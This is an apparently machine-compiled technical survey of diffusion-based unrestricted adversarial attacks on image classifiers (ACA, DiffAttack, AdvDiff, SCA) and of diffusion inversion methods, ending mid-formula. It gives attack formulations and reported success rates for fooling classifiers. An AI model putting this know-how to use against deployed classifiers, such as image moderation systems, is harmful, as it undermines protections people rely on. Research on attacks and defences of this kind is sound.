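# Adversarial images made by diffusion inversion and latent optimisation

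## Adversarial images and diffusion models: the background

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that an image classifier mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly. The classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, which in most of this research is the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet photo collection. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and for years attackers produced it by adding faint noise to the pixels. Since 2023 researchers have also used diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. They work out the noisy code from which the model would redraw a given photograph, change that code slightly, and run the model again.

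*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Zhaoyu Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), in which Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image generator, redraws a photograph from an altered code. In one example, a photograph of a hot-air balloon comes out with a different sky colour and balloon texture. A person still sees a hot-air balloon, but the classifier no longer labels it as one. The widely used classifier ResNet-50 mislabelled 7.0% of 1,000 original ImageNet photographs and 8.0% of the copies that Stable Diffusion redrew from unaltered codes, so redrawing alone added few errors. When the attackers altered the codes to fool ResNet-50 itself, it mislabelled 88.3% of the redrawn images.

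### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be the original picture, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier. A loss $\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)$, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_f(y\mid x')$, grows as the classifier puts less probability on the correct label. The classic attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that makes this loss as large as possible while $\delta$ itself stays small:

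$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit for $L_\infty$ is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale that an ordinary image file uses for each colour channel.

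Both norms depend on how much each value changes, not on how the changes are arranged. Adding 8/255 to every pixel makes a picture look slightly lighter. Adding 8/255 to a random half of the pixels and subtracting it from the rest makes a clear sky look grainy, yet both changes have the same $L_\infty$ norm and the same $L_2$ norm. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Jianqi Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that several pixel attacks keep $L_\infty$ low but still leave visible noise, and it proposes DiffAttack in response. A change can also have a large norm and go unnoticed. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wall in the background of a photograph. The wall would look natural in many colours, so an attacker can change its colour by far more than a pixel budget would allow without a viewer noticing anything odd.

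Attackers have a second reason to drop the pixel bound: defenders have prepared for attacks that stay within it. Smoothing the picture before classification can remove fine noise, and adversarial training (training the classifier on attacked pictures) makes the classifier much less sensitive to changes within the same norm. For some classifiers, a defender can prove that no change below a given size will alter the label. These defences don't guarantee protection against larger changes, such as repainting a wall in the picture.

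An unrestricted attack therefore swaps the bound for a condition on how the result looks. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues write it this way:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x'),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'\ \text{is natural}.$$

The trouble is that nobody can compute "is natural". In practice researchers put two things in its place. They trust a generator that has learned from millions of photographs to produce natural pictures, and they add a penalty for straying from the original. Yuhang Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, give the general form of the penalised problem, here for an attack that aims at a particular wrong label $y_{\text{tar}}$:

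$$\min_{x'}\ c_1\,d(x,x')+c_2\,\mathcal{L}(x',\,y_{\text{tar}}),$$

where $d$ is some distance between pictures and the weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the exchange rate between staying close and causing the error. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats the two aims as being in conflict, and most of the design choices in this field are attempts to manage that conflict.

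Fazlija and colleagues give a testable definition. The original picture must have only one correct label, and the classifier must assign it. The altered picture must meet three conditions: most people still give it the original label, the classifier does not, and people's average rating of how modified it looks is within a tolerance $\Delta$ of their average rating for real pictures from the same source. They set $\Delta$ at 0.2. They compare pictures from the same source because ImageNet photographs are often old, badly lit and full of artefacts, and an altered copy should not fail for keeping those flaws. An attack that limits changes to the generator's latent code still counts as unrestricted under this definition, since the pixel values can change freely. When the team showed 346 people pictures from three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks, none of the six attacks met the definition,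 which is a good reason to read "imperceptible" in an attack paper's title as an aim.

### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights, and can compute exactly how the loss responds to each small change in the input (the gradient). Few attackers outside a laboratory have this access. A transfer attack doesn't require it. The attacker computes the adversarial image on a surrogate, a classifier they control, and submits it to the target in the hope that both classifiers make the same mistake.

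Adversarial images often fail to fool models other than the one used to make them. Jianqi Chen and colleagues ran MI-FGSM, a standard pixel attack, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.7% to zero, while that of ViT-B, a transformer classifier, fell only from 93.7% to 67.3% on the same images, because the noise was fitted to ResNet-50. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the surrogate and the target were the same model, so papers usually mark the white-box entries in their tables.

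An attacker with query access sends pictures to the target and observes its outputs. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, while score-based attacks also use the probabilities. NES, a score-based method, estimates the gradient, which the attacker cannot compute directly. It shifts the input slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the two scores, and averages many such comparisons. Query attacks on pixels can take thousands of queries per picture. Yuhang Chen and colleagues applied six score-based attacks, including NES, to the codes of a diffusion model instead of to pixels, and report their main results at 720 queries per picture.

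### How a latent diffusion model draws a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it does this on a compressed version of the picture. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns a picture $x$ into a smaller array of numbers, the clean latent $z_0=\mathcal{E}(x)$. For a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent is 64 by 64 by 4 and has 1/48 as many numbers as the picture.

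Noise comes next. A fixed schedule $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_T$ sets how much noise each step adds, and with $\alpha_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$ one can jump straight from the clean latent to any noise level $t$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

As $t$ rises, the first coefficient shrinks and the second grows. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues give $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ as about 14.58 at $t=1000$, Stable Diffusion's last noise level. The original latent is therefore scaled down to roughly 7% of its strength, and $z_T$ is almost pure noise.

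A network $\epsilon_\theta$, usually a U-Net, is trained to predict the added noise $\varepsilon$ from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the noise level $t$. Training minimises the squared error $\|\varepsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|^2$, averaged over many images, noise levels and draws of noise. This objective does not involve labels or classifiers.

To generate a picture, the sampler starts at $z_T$ and works down. The attacks discussed here use the DDIM sampler (the letters stand for denoising diffusion implicit model), and each of its steps has two parts. First it takes the predicted noise, $\tilde\epsilon$, and solves the noising equation for the clean latent:

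$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\tilde\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

This estimate is poor when $z_t$ is very noisy, so the sampler does not stop there. It puts most of the noise back, at the slightly lower level $t-1$ and in the same predicted direction:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\tilde\epsilon .$$

Let $r_t=\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$ be the ratio of noise to picture at level $t$. Substituting the first line into the second and dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}$ then puts the whole step in one line:

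$$\frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}}=\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}-(r_t-r_{t-1})\,\tilde\epsilon .$$

The sampler need not use all 1,000 levels. ACA takes 50 steps and DiffAttack 20, and $t-1$ then means the next level on the shortened list. The older DDPM sampler adds fresh random noise at every step, but the version of DDIM that these attacks use adds none, so the same starting latent and prompt always produce the same picture. This makes it possible to run the sampler backwards from a photograph, which is called DDIM inversion.

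A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding $\mathcal{C}$, a list of vectors, and the U-Net's cross-attention layers relate those vectors to regions of the picture. The noise prediction now also depends on the embedding and is written $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal{C})$. After the last denoising step, a decoder turns the clean latent back into pixels.

### Guidance, and what w means

On its own the prompt steers the picture weakly. Classifier-free guidance strengthens it by running the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty text $\varnothing$, and combining the two predictions:

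$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal{C})-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The number $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $w=1$ the two empty-text terms cancel, leaving the plain conditional prediction. Above 1 the formula extrapolates beyond that prediction. For example, if one entry is 0.4 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, Stable Diffusion's default of $w=7.5$ gives 1.15. By Bayes' rule, the bracketed difference, with its sign reversed and suitably rescaled, approximates the gradient of $\log p(\mathcal{C}\mid z_t)$. Guidance therefore acts like a classifier built into the generator, moving the latent towards pictures that fit the prompt better.

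A second convention is also in use, which causes confusion. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, explain guidance with the formula above, but their algorithm computes $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal{C})-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$. In this version, $w=0$ gives the plain conditional prediction, and a scale of 6.5 is equivalent to 7.5 in the first formula. All values of $w$ below follow the first formula.

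### From recolouring to diffusion

Before diffusion models, unrestricted attacks altered one chosen property of a picture. Shape attacks such as ADef bend the picture slightly, texture attacks change the patterns on surfaces, and colour attacks shift hues where people tolerate it. ColorFool relies on someone manually choosing the regions where people notice colour, while Natural Color Fool draws on the colour distributions of the annotated scenes in ADE20K. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues compared the three families with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and nine other classifiers as targets. ADef's pictures caused errors 9.09% of the time on average, only slightly above the 6.83% average for clean photographs. The texture attack tAdv reached 25.97% and Natural Color Fool 41.90%. Colour attacks transferred best between classifiers, but an attack that can only repaint regions someone has judged safe loses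 much of the freedom an unrestricted attack is meant to have.

Another line of work searched for adversarial images inside a generator, at first a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a random vector into an image in a single pass. According to *ScoreAdv* (2025), Zhao, Dua and Singh altered these vectors in 2018, but the image quality was limited. The same year, Song and colleagues searched the input noise of a GAN and introduced the term "unrestricted adversarial examples". Dai and colleagues attribute the poor image quality to attacks moving the vector away from the ordinary random vectors on which the GAN was trained. A diffusion model allows the change to be made over many small steps instead of in one large one. In May 2023, DiffAttack and ACA both moved the search into the latents of Stable Diffusion. Jianqi Chen and colleagues gave two reasons for this choice. First, denoising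 removes much of the fine noise that makes pixel attacks noticeable. Second, a model that has learned to connect words with image regions already works as a rough recogniser, so a change that misleads it may also mislead classifiers.

### Changing a photograph or drawing a new picture

DiffAttack and ACA start from an existing photograph. AdvDiff starts from random noise and a class name, say "mushroom", and draws a mushroom that did not exist before. Guidance pulls the picture towards the correct class $y$ as usual. After each denoising step Dai and colleagues add a small push from the classifier under attack towards a wrong label $y_a$:

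$$z^{*}_{t-1}=z_{t-1}+\sigma_t^{2}\,s\,\nabla_{z_{t-1}}\log p_f(y_a\mid z_{t-1}),$$

where $s$ sets the strength and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise at that step. Once the picture is finished, they feed the classifier's verdict back into the starting noise and draw again, for five rounds on ImageNet.

With full access to the target model, AdvDiff succeeds 99.8% of the time against ResNet-50 and 92.4% against an adversarially trained version. AutoAttack, a strong pixel attack under an 8/255 bound, drops from 95.1% to 56.2%. AdvDiff images computed on ResNet-50 transfer less well, raising the error rate on ViT-B to only 17.8%. A variant that accepts any wrong label reached 36.0%, with somewhat lower image quality.

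A picture generated from noise also lacks a label that people have checked, as a photograph's label can be, and has only the one the prompt asked for. If the generator draws something that looks like the target class instead, the attack counts as a success even though the classifier is right. Dai and colleagues call these flipped-label examples. They found them often with GANs and seldom with AdvDiff, though their evidence is indirect. A score for how many generated pictures resemble real ones fell from 0.95 to 0.81 when they attacked through BigGAN, and from 0.94 to 0.90 with AdvDiff. A generated picture also has no original to compare it with, which is why Fazlija and colleagues leave such pictures out of their definition. When an attack begins by inverting a photograph, the photograph supplies both the label and the standard of comparison.

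### The measures

| Measure | What it gives | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of adversarial images that the target misclassifies | Higher |
| FID (Fréchet Inception distance) | Distance between two sets of pictures, from the statistics of their features in a neural network | Lower |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Difference between two pictures in network features, weighted to fit human judgements | Lower |
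| SSIM (structural similarity) | Local agreement of two pictures in brightness, contrast and structure; 1 means identical | Higher |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Pixel error between two pictures on a logarithmic scale, in decibels | Higher |
| CLIP similarity | Agreement in meaning between two pictures, or a picture and a text, according to the image–text model CLIP | Higher |

Papers measure attack success differently. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues count every misclassified picture, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack, so their success rate starts at 6.83%, the classifier's error rate on clean photographs. *You Only Look One Step* (2025), which also alters a generator's starting noise, discards the pictures that the classifier already mislabels and counts successes among the remaining 1,179. Jianqi Chen and colleagues instead report the target classifier's accuracy,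 so a lower number means a stronger attack.

The baseline for FID also varies between papers. FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it can miss a badly distorted picture among many good ones, and its value depends on the choice and size of those sets. In the DiffAttack paper, the 1,000 untouched photographs already score 57.8 against ImageNet's validation set, while in the AdvDiff paper, unattacked pictures from the generator score 12.3. An FID of 20 would therefore be a clear loss of quality in the AdvDiff paper but far better than the untouched photographs' score in the DiffAttack paper.

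## Finding the latent that regenerates a picture

An attack on a photograph needs a starting latent, which must be computed from the photograph. DDIM inversion does this by running the sampler backwards, from the clean latent $z_0$ to a noisier one. The method is quick and needs no training, but it is inexact, so the regenerated picture differs from the photograph even before the attacker changes anything.

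### Running the sampler backwards

Solving the one-line DDIM step for the noisier latent gives

$$\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}=\frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}}+(r_t-r_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal C),$$

with the plain conditional prediction ($w=1$) as the noise estimate. The equation is exact, but nobody can evaluate it directly, because the unknown $z_t$ is also the network's input on the right-hand side. DDIM inversion gets round this by feeding the network the latent it already has:

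$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal C)\approx\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,\mathcal C).$$

The network therefore receives the correct noise level $t$ but a latent that is slightly too clean for that level. This causes little error when neighbouring latents are close together and the prediction changes slowly between them.

Take a latent with a single entry, $z_{t-1}=1.0$, and let $\alpha_{t-1}=0.9$ and $\alpha_t=0.8$. Then $r_{t-1}=0.333$ and $r_t=0.5$. If the network predicts 0.30 from the known latent, inversion gives

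$$z_t=\sqrt{0.8}\left(\frac{1.0}{\sqrt{0.9}}+0.167\times0.30\right)=0.9875 .$$

On the way back, the network receives 0.9875 instead of 1.0 and predicts, say, 0.35. The sampler now subtracts more noise than the inversion added:

$$z^{*}_{t-1}=\sqrt{0.9}\left(\frac{0.9875}{\sqrt{0.8}}-0.167\times0.35\right)=0.992 .$$

The round trip has lost 0.008. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreeInv*, give the general formula for one such step:

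$$|z^{*}_{t-1}-z_{t-1}|=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,(r_t-r_{t-1})\,\big|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\mathcal C)-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,\mathcal C)\big| .$$

In the example this is $0.949\times0.167\times0.05$. Smaller steps help because they shrink the factor $r_t-r_{t-1}$ and bring the two latents closer together.

Over a whole trajectory the errors add up. If $z^{*}_t$ stands for the latents on the way back, adding all the inversion steps and subtracting all the denoising steps leaves

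$$z^{*}_0-z_0=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-r_{t-1})\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,\mathcal C)-\epsilon_\theta(z^{*}_t,t,\mathcal C)\big].$$

The terms can have either sign, so some cancel. But after the first denoising step, the network receives $z^{*}_t$, which contains the errors of earlier steps, instead of the latents from the inversion. This usually makes the next prediction worse. The factors $r_t-r_{t-1}$ add up to about 14.5 in Stable Diffusion, so a constant mismatch of 0.05 would shift an entry of $z_0$ by about 0.7. Real mismatches vary, and the shift is usually smaller.

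Inversion still leaves a measurable reconstruction error. Bao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion with 50 steps to invert and redraw the pictures in PIE-Bench, an editing benchmark of 700 photographs and artificial images. The average PSNR was 25.04 dB, or a root-mean-square pixel error of roughly 14 levels out of 255. The largest error in a picture can't be smaller than its root-mean-square error, so a typical reconstruction exceeds the 8/255 limit of the classic pixel attacks even before any adversarial change.

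### Where the picture came from

How much must be recovered depends on the picture's history. Someone who generated a picture and kept the random seed, prompt, model and sampler settings doesn't need inversion, because the seed fixes $z_T$ and rerunning the deterministic sampler reproduces the same latents. An attacker in this position can alter the starting noise directly, as AdvDiff does.

If only the image file of a generated picture survives, a latent that produces the picture still exists, but it isn't in the file. Inversion must start from pixels that the file format has rounded or compressed, and the person doing it must guess the model, prompt and settings. Researchers like to test inversion on generated pictures because they can keep the true noise and compare it with the recovered noise. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) did this for seven diffusion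 models with $w=1$ and 100 steps. For Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor of Stable Diffusion, the recovered entries differed from the true ones by an average of 0.30 in smooth areas and 0.26 elsewhere. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so these errors are sizeable, especially since the model and settings were known.

A photograph was not generated from noise, so there is no true noise to compare the recovered latent with, and the generator may have no latent that reproduces the picture exactly. The only test is to regenerate the photograph from the recovered latent and compare the result with the original. When Staniszewski and colleagues did this with SDXL, some reconstructions of real pictures were visibly wrong. A moderate loss of fidelity may be acceptable for an attack, since regeneration alone caused few extra errors in the ACA experiments.

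The encoder and decoder also introduce error, because the compression loses some detail. Even if inversion and denoising returned $z_0$ perfectly, the decoder would output $\mathcal D(\mathcal E(x))$ rather than $x$. In *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Samuel, Meiri and colleagues (2023) plot the PSNR of encoding and decoding alone as the upper limit for any inversion method. An inversion method described as exact recovers $z_0$, but the decoded image still differs from the photograph.

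### The picture left in the noise

A good reconstruction does not prove that inversion has found proper noise. In real starting noise, each entry is independent of its neighbours. To test this in inverted latents, Staniszewski and colleagues cut them into 8-by-8 patches and averaged the 20 strongest correlations between entries in each patch. Pure noise scores about 0.04, because some correlations arise by chance. SDXL's inverted latents scored 0.155, and those of DeepFloyd IF, a model that works directly on pixels, scored 0.498. Only the latents from a model trained on centred faces came close to pure noise, at 0.045.

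The correlations in the inverted latent follow the content of the picture. The team called an area plain if neighbouring pixels differed by less than a small threshold, which picks out skies, seas and walls. In DeepFloyd IF, the inverted latent had a standard deviation of 0.46 in plain areas and 0.72 elsewhere, compared with 1.0 for true noise. In DiT, a latent diffusion model built on a transformer, the values were 0.43 and 0.54. The coarse shapes of objects are visible in the inverted latent, with a smoother background around them.

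To find where this comes from, they restarted the inversion at each step from the exact latent, so that errors from earlier steps would not carry over. The error is concentrated in the earliest steps, when the latent is still almost clean. In DiT, the first 10% of inversion steps accounted for 60% of the total error in plain areas and 45% elsewhere. A plausible reason is that the network has to predict noise at the first inversion step from a latent with no added noise. Textured areas contain fine variation from which it can predict some noise, but plain areas contain almost none, so its predictions there are too uniform. Running more steps reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. DeepFloyd IF's correlation score fell from 0.783 with 10 steps to 0.249 with 1,000, which is still six times that of pure noise.

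This structure makes the latent harder to edit. Staniszewski and colleagues generated pictures from known noise with one prompt, inverted them, and then denoised both the inverted latents and the original noise with a different prompt. In DeepFloyd IF, agreement with the new prompt was 0.649 for the original noise and 0.614 for the inverted latent, while agreement with the old prompt rose from 0.273 to 0.353. Directional CLIP similarity, which compares the change in the picture with the change in the text, fell from 0.776 to 0.676. Pictures made from inverted latents also had less new detail, especially in plain areas. Under lossless compression, these areas took 16.7% fewer bits per pixel than in pictures made from the original noise, against 6.7% fewer for textured areas. The latent still contains the old plain area, such as a sky, and the model tends to draw it again.

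Blending two inverted latents works poorly for a related reason. Pictures generated from mixtures of two true noises kept their quality at every mixing ratio, while mixtures of inverted latents gave poorer and less varied pictures towards the middle.

An adversarial attack changes the latent by following a classifier's gradient rather than by swapping the prompt, so these numbers do not carry over directly, though the direction of the effect probably does. A latent that still holds the picture's outline helps the attacker stay close to the photograph but leaves less freedom to change its flat areas, where an unrestricted attack might, for example, repaint a wall.

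As a remedy, Staniszewski and colleagues propose skipping the first 2–4% of inversion steps, adding random noise to reach the noise level those steps would have reached, and inverting from there.

In SDXL, replacing 4% of the steps lowered the correlation from 0.166 to 0.120, close to the 0.115 of fully random noise in that test, and raised agreement with a new prompt from 0.695 to 0.722. The researchers call the loss in reconstruction quality minimal. That is generous when the result must stay close to a given photograph, since SSIM fell from 0.814 to 0.716 in SDXL and from 0.839 to 0.658 in DiT. They also argue that the extra average pixel error, about 1%, is below the limit usually considered invisible in work on adversarial attacks. But that limit applies to every pixel, and an image with a small average error can still have large errors in a few places.

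### Storing noise instead of predicting it

Edit-friendly DDPM inversion avoids the circular equation altogether. It uses the DDPM sampler, in which one step reads

$$z_{t-1}=\mu_t(z_t)+\sigma_t\,n_t .$$

Here $\mu_t(z_t)$ is the network's estimate of the cleaner latent, $n_t$ is the fresh noise, called a noise map, and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. In ordinary generation the noise maps are random. In *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (2023), Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli choose them so that the sampler reproduces a given picture.

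They start by making a noisy version $z_t$ of the clean latent at every level $t$, each with its own independent draw of noise.

They then work out which noise map would carry the sampler from each of these latents to the next cleaner one:

$$n_t=\frac{z_{t-1}-\mu_t(z_t)}{\sigma_t}.$$

Both latents on the right are already known, so no approximation is needed. Starting at $z_T$ and replaying the noise maps with the same prompt returns $z_0$ exactly, up to rounding.

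This exact reconstruction is weak evidence of how well the model can represent the photograph, because the noise maps record whatever the network's estimate leaves out. As the paper points out, any sequence of latents that ends in the real picture would yield noise maps that reproduce it. With 50 steps on a 512 by 512 picture, the starting latent and the maps together hold about 836,000 numbers, more than the picture's 786,000 colour values.

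The method is useful for editing because it draws the noise for each $z_t$ independently. In ordinary noising, $z_t$ is $z_{t-1}$ with a little noise added, so the two share most of their noise. With independent draws they differ much more, and the noise maps must account for that difference. The maps therefore have a higher variance than the sampler's usual noise and carry a stronger imprint of the picture. With the usual noise maps, keeping the maps and changing the prompt alters the layout of the scene, even for a generated picture whose true maps are known.

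Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, apply this inversion to adversarial images. Their Semantic-Consistent Unrestricted Adversarial Attack uses a detailed caption of the photograph, generated by a multimodal language model, as the prompt. It also replaces the basic sampler with DPM-Solver++, which computes $\mu_t$ from two neighbouring latents instead of one and so needs only 10–20 steps. Pan and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacks that need, for example, 1,000 steps for an accurate inversion, although ACA and DiffAttack both run with far fewer. The attack then keeps the noise maps fixed and changes only $z_T$. This also changes the estimates $\mu_t$, so the reconstruction is no longer exact, but the imprint in the maps still pulls the result towards the original.

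Samuel and colleagues object that these methods struggle with fine detail during editing, need many steps for good results and must store $T+1$ latents for every picture. SCA's faster sampler addresses part of this by using fewer steps, which also reduces the number of latents to store.

### Samplers that can undo each step

Another way to avoid the circular equation is to redesign the sampler. Wallace, Gokul and Naik, in *EDICT* (2022), run two copies of the latent, $z$ and $y$, side by side and update each one with a noise prediction made from the other. A denoising step reads

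$$
\begin{aligned}
z' &= a_t z_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,\mathcal C), & z_{t-1}&=p\,z'+(1-p)\,y',\\
y' &= a_t y_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z',t,\mathcal C), & y_{t-1}&=p\,y'+(1-p)\,z_{t-1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The coefficients $a_t=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t}$ and $b_t=-\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,(r_t-r_{t-1})$ come from the ordinary DDIM step. The right-hand column mixes the two copies in a proportion set by $p$, which lies between 0 and 1. Without this mixing, the copies drift apart and the pictures are distorted.

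To go backwards, one undoes the operations in reverse order. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023), which uses EDICT to encode pictures before optimising their latents, writes this out:

$$
\begin{aligned}
y' &= \frac{y_{t-1}-(1-p)\,z_{t-1}}{p}, & z' &= \frac{z_{t-1}-(1-p)\,y'}{p},\\
y_t &= \frac{y'-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z',t,\mathcal C)}{a_t}, & z_t &= \frac{z'-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,\mathcal C)}{a_t}.
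\end{aligned}
$$

The mixing equations give $z'$ and the line before gives $y_t$, so every input to the network is available when it is needed. The inversion therefore makes exactly the same predictions that denoising will make, and recovers $z_0$ to machine precision.

EDICT's exact inversion takes two network evaluations per step, where DDIM takes one. *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) aims to remove the extra evaluation while keeping the inversion exact. *Rex* (2025), which treats exact inversion as a case of solving a differential equation reversibly, makes a more basic criticism. It cites a proof that EDICT's error in a single step shrinks only in proportion to the step size $h$. Since a run needs about $1/h$ steps, the accumulated error need not vanish as the steps get finer, and *Rex* calls the method generally unsuitable in practice. A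 sampler can retrace its own path exactly even if that path is a poor approximation of the one the model defines.

Results for editing are mixed. Bao and colleagues tested several inversion methods on PIE-Bench, pairing each with the same editing technique, Prompt-to-Prompt. The table shows the PSNR outside the edited area and the CLIP similarity between the edited area and the new prompt.

| Inversion method | PSNR of the background (dB) | Agreement with the new prompt | Inversion time (s) | Memory (MB) |
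|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 17.84 | 22.33 | 4 | 3,031 |
| Edit-friendly DDPM | 25.96 | 22.61 | 16 | 13,595 |
| EDICT | 29.79 | 20.32 | 81 | 12,325 |
| FreeInv | 26.03 | 22.33 | 4 | 3,031 |

Of the methods in the table, EDICT preserves the background best but follows the new prompt worst, and Bao and colleagues conclude that its fidelity hinders editing. Edit-friendly inversion scores almost 4 dB lower than EDICT on background preservation but follows the prompt best.

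During inversion, FreeInv rotates the latent by a random multiple of 90 degrees before each noise prediction, then repeats the same rotation at the matching step when regenerating the picture. The method is based on averaging the predictions for several pictures, which gives a mismatch no larger than the average of their individual mismatches because errors of opposite sign cancel. FreeInv uses one random rotation per step in place of that average, which adds almost no computation. In reconstruction without editing, it raised the PSNR from 25.04 to 27.64 dB.

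### Solving for the noisier latent

Iterative solvers keep the ordinary DDIM sampler and solve its circular equation numerically. The simplest, fixed-point iteration, feeds the result of DDIM inversion into the network as a better guess for $z_t$, computes a new $z_t$, and repeats.

In the one-entry example, suppose that the prediction changes linearly from 0.30 at a latent of 1.0 to 0.35 at 0.9875. The successive estimates of $z_t$ are then 0.9875, 0.9950, 0.9905 and 0.9932, and they converge to 0.9922. The network predicts 0.331 at that latent, and denoising with this prediction returns exactly 1.0. The estimates converge because each correction is about 60% as large as the one before. If the prediction changed more than 1.7 times as steeply with the latent, the corrections would grow and the method would fail.

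Samuel and colleagues use the Newton–Raphson method, which follows the slope of the error and usually needs fewer rounds. In its standard form it requires the derivative of every output entry with respect to every input entry, and a Stable Diffusion latent has about 16,000 entries. They therefore reduce the mismatch to a single number, the sum of its absolute values. This made the solver fast but led to poor pictures. The equation has several approximate solutions, and the solver often jumped to one that lay far from the latents on which the network was trained. They correct this with a second term:

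$$F(z_t)=\|z_t-f(z_t)\|_1+\lambda\,G(z_t),$$

where $f$ is the right-hand side of the inversion equation, scaled to give $z_t$, and $G$ grows with the distance between $z_t$ and the value that ordinary noising would produce on average. One or two rounds per step are then enough. On 5,000 photographs from the COCO collection, the reconstructions came close to the ceiling set by the encoder and decoder.

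Whether iteration helps depends on the size of the steps. Samuel and colleagues edited pictures with SDXL-Turbo, which draws a picture in four steps and so leaves large gaps between neighbouring latents. The background PSNR was 18.59 dB with DDIM inversion, 27.11 dB with ReNoise, an iterative method that averages several predictions, and 30.22 dB with their own method. Staniszewski and colleagues compared methods on the full SDXL model, allowing each 50 network evaluations. Fifty plain DDIM steps gave 27.58 dB, while 25 ReNoise steps with two evaluations each gave 24.81 dB. ReNoise also left most of the correlations in the latent, which scored 0.14, compared with 0.16 for DDIM inversion and 0.08 for noise. Other methods, such as null-text inversion, leave the latent unchanged and tune the embedding of the empty prompt.

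### Rectified-flow models

Many newer generators, among them FLUX from Black Forest Labs, are rectified-flow models. In training, they mix a clean latent and pure noise in a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\,z_1$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The network $u_\theta$ learns to predict the velocity $z_1-z_0$ along that line. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise and takes steps of size $h$ against the velocity:

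$$z_{t-h}=z_t-h\,u_\theta(z_t,t).$$

Inverting this step is circular in the same way, because it needs the velocity at the noisier latent, which is still unknown. Plain inversion again uses the velocity at the known latent instead. If the paths were straight, the two velocities would be equal and inversion would be exact. Kim, Yoon and Hong (2026), in *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness*, say that learned paths bend because the network averages over many pairs of pictures and noises and because it makes errors.

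FLUX has been harder to invert than the older models. Bao and colleagues measured a PSNR of only 14.92 dB for plain inversion on PIE-Bench, against 25.04 dB for Stable Diffusion. RF-Solver, which approximates the curve of the path more closely, reached 26.38 dB, and FreeInv's rotations reached 29.24 dB. Staniszewski and colleagues found correlated latents in FLUX too, with a score of 0.27 against 0.14 for noise. Agreement with a new prompt dropped from 81.5 for the original noise to 56.4 for the inverted latent, while in SDXL it dropped only from 73.3 to 69.6. But the flat areas of FLUX's latents kept nearly all their variation, with a variance of 0.94, so low variation in areas such as skies and walls can't be the main reason for the drop.

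Researchers disagree about what to do with the bends. Kim and colleagues ran fixed-point inversion on the same picture from several random starting points. The results all nearly solved the equation, but they lay about ten times farther apart than their remaining errors could explain. Reconstructions were better when the path through the chosen solutions was straighter. Their method, SelFix, therefore extends the average velocity of the preceding steps in a straight line and draws each iteration towards that point:

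$$z^{(k)}=\lambda_k\,a+(1-\lambda_k)\,P\big(z^{(k-1)}\big).$$

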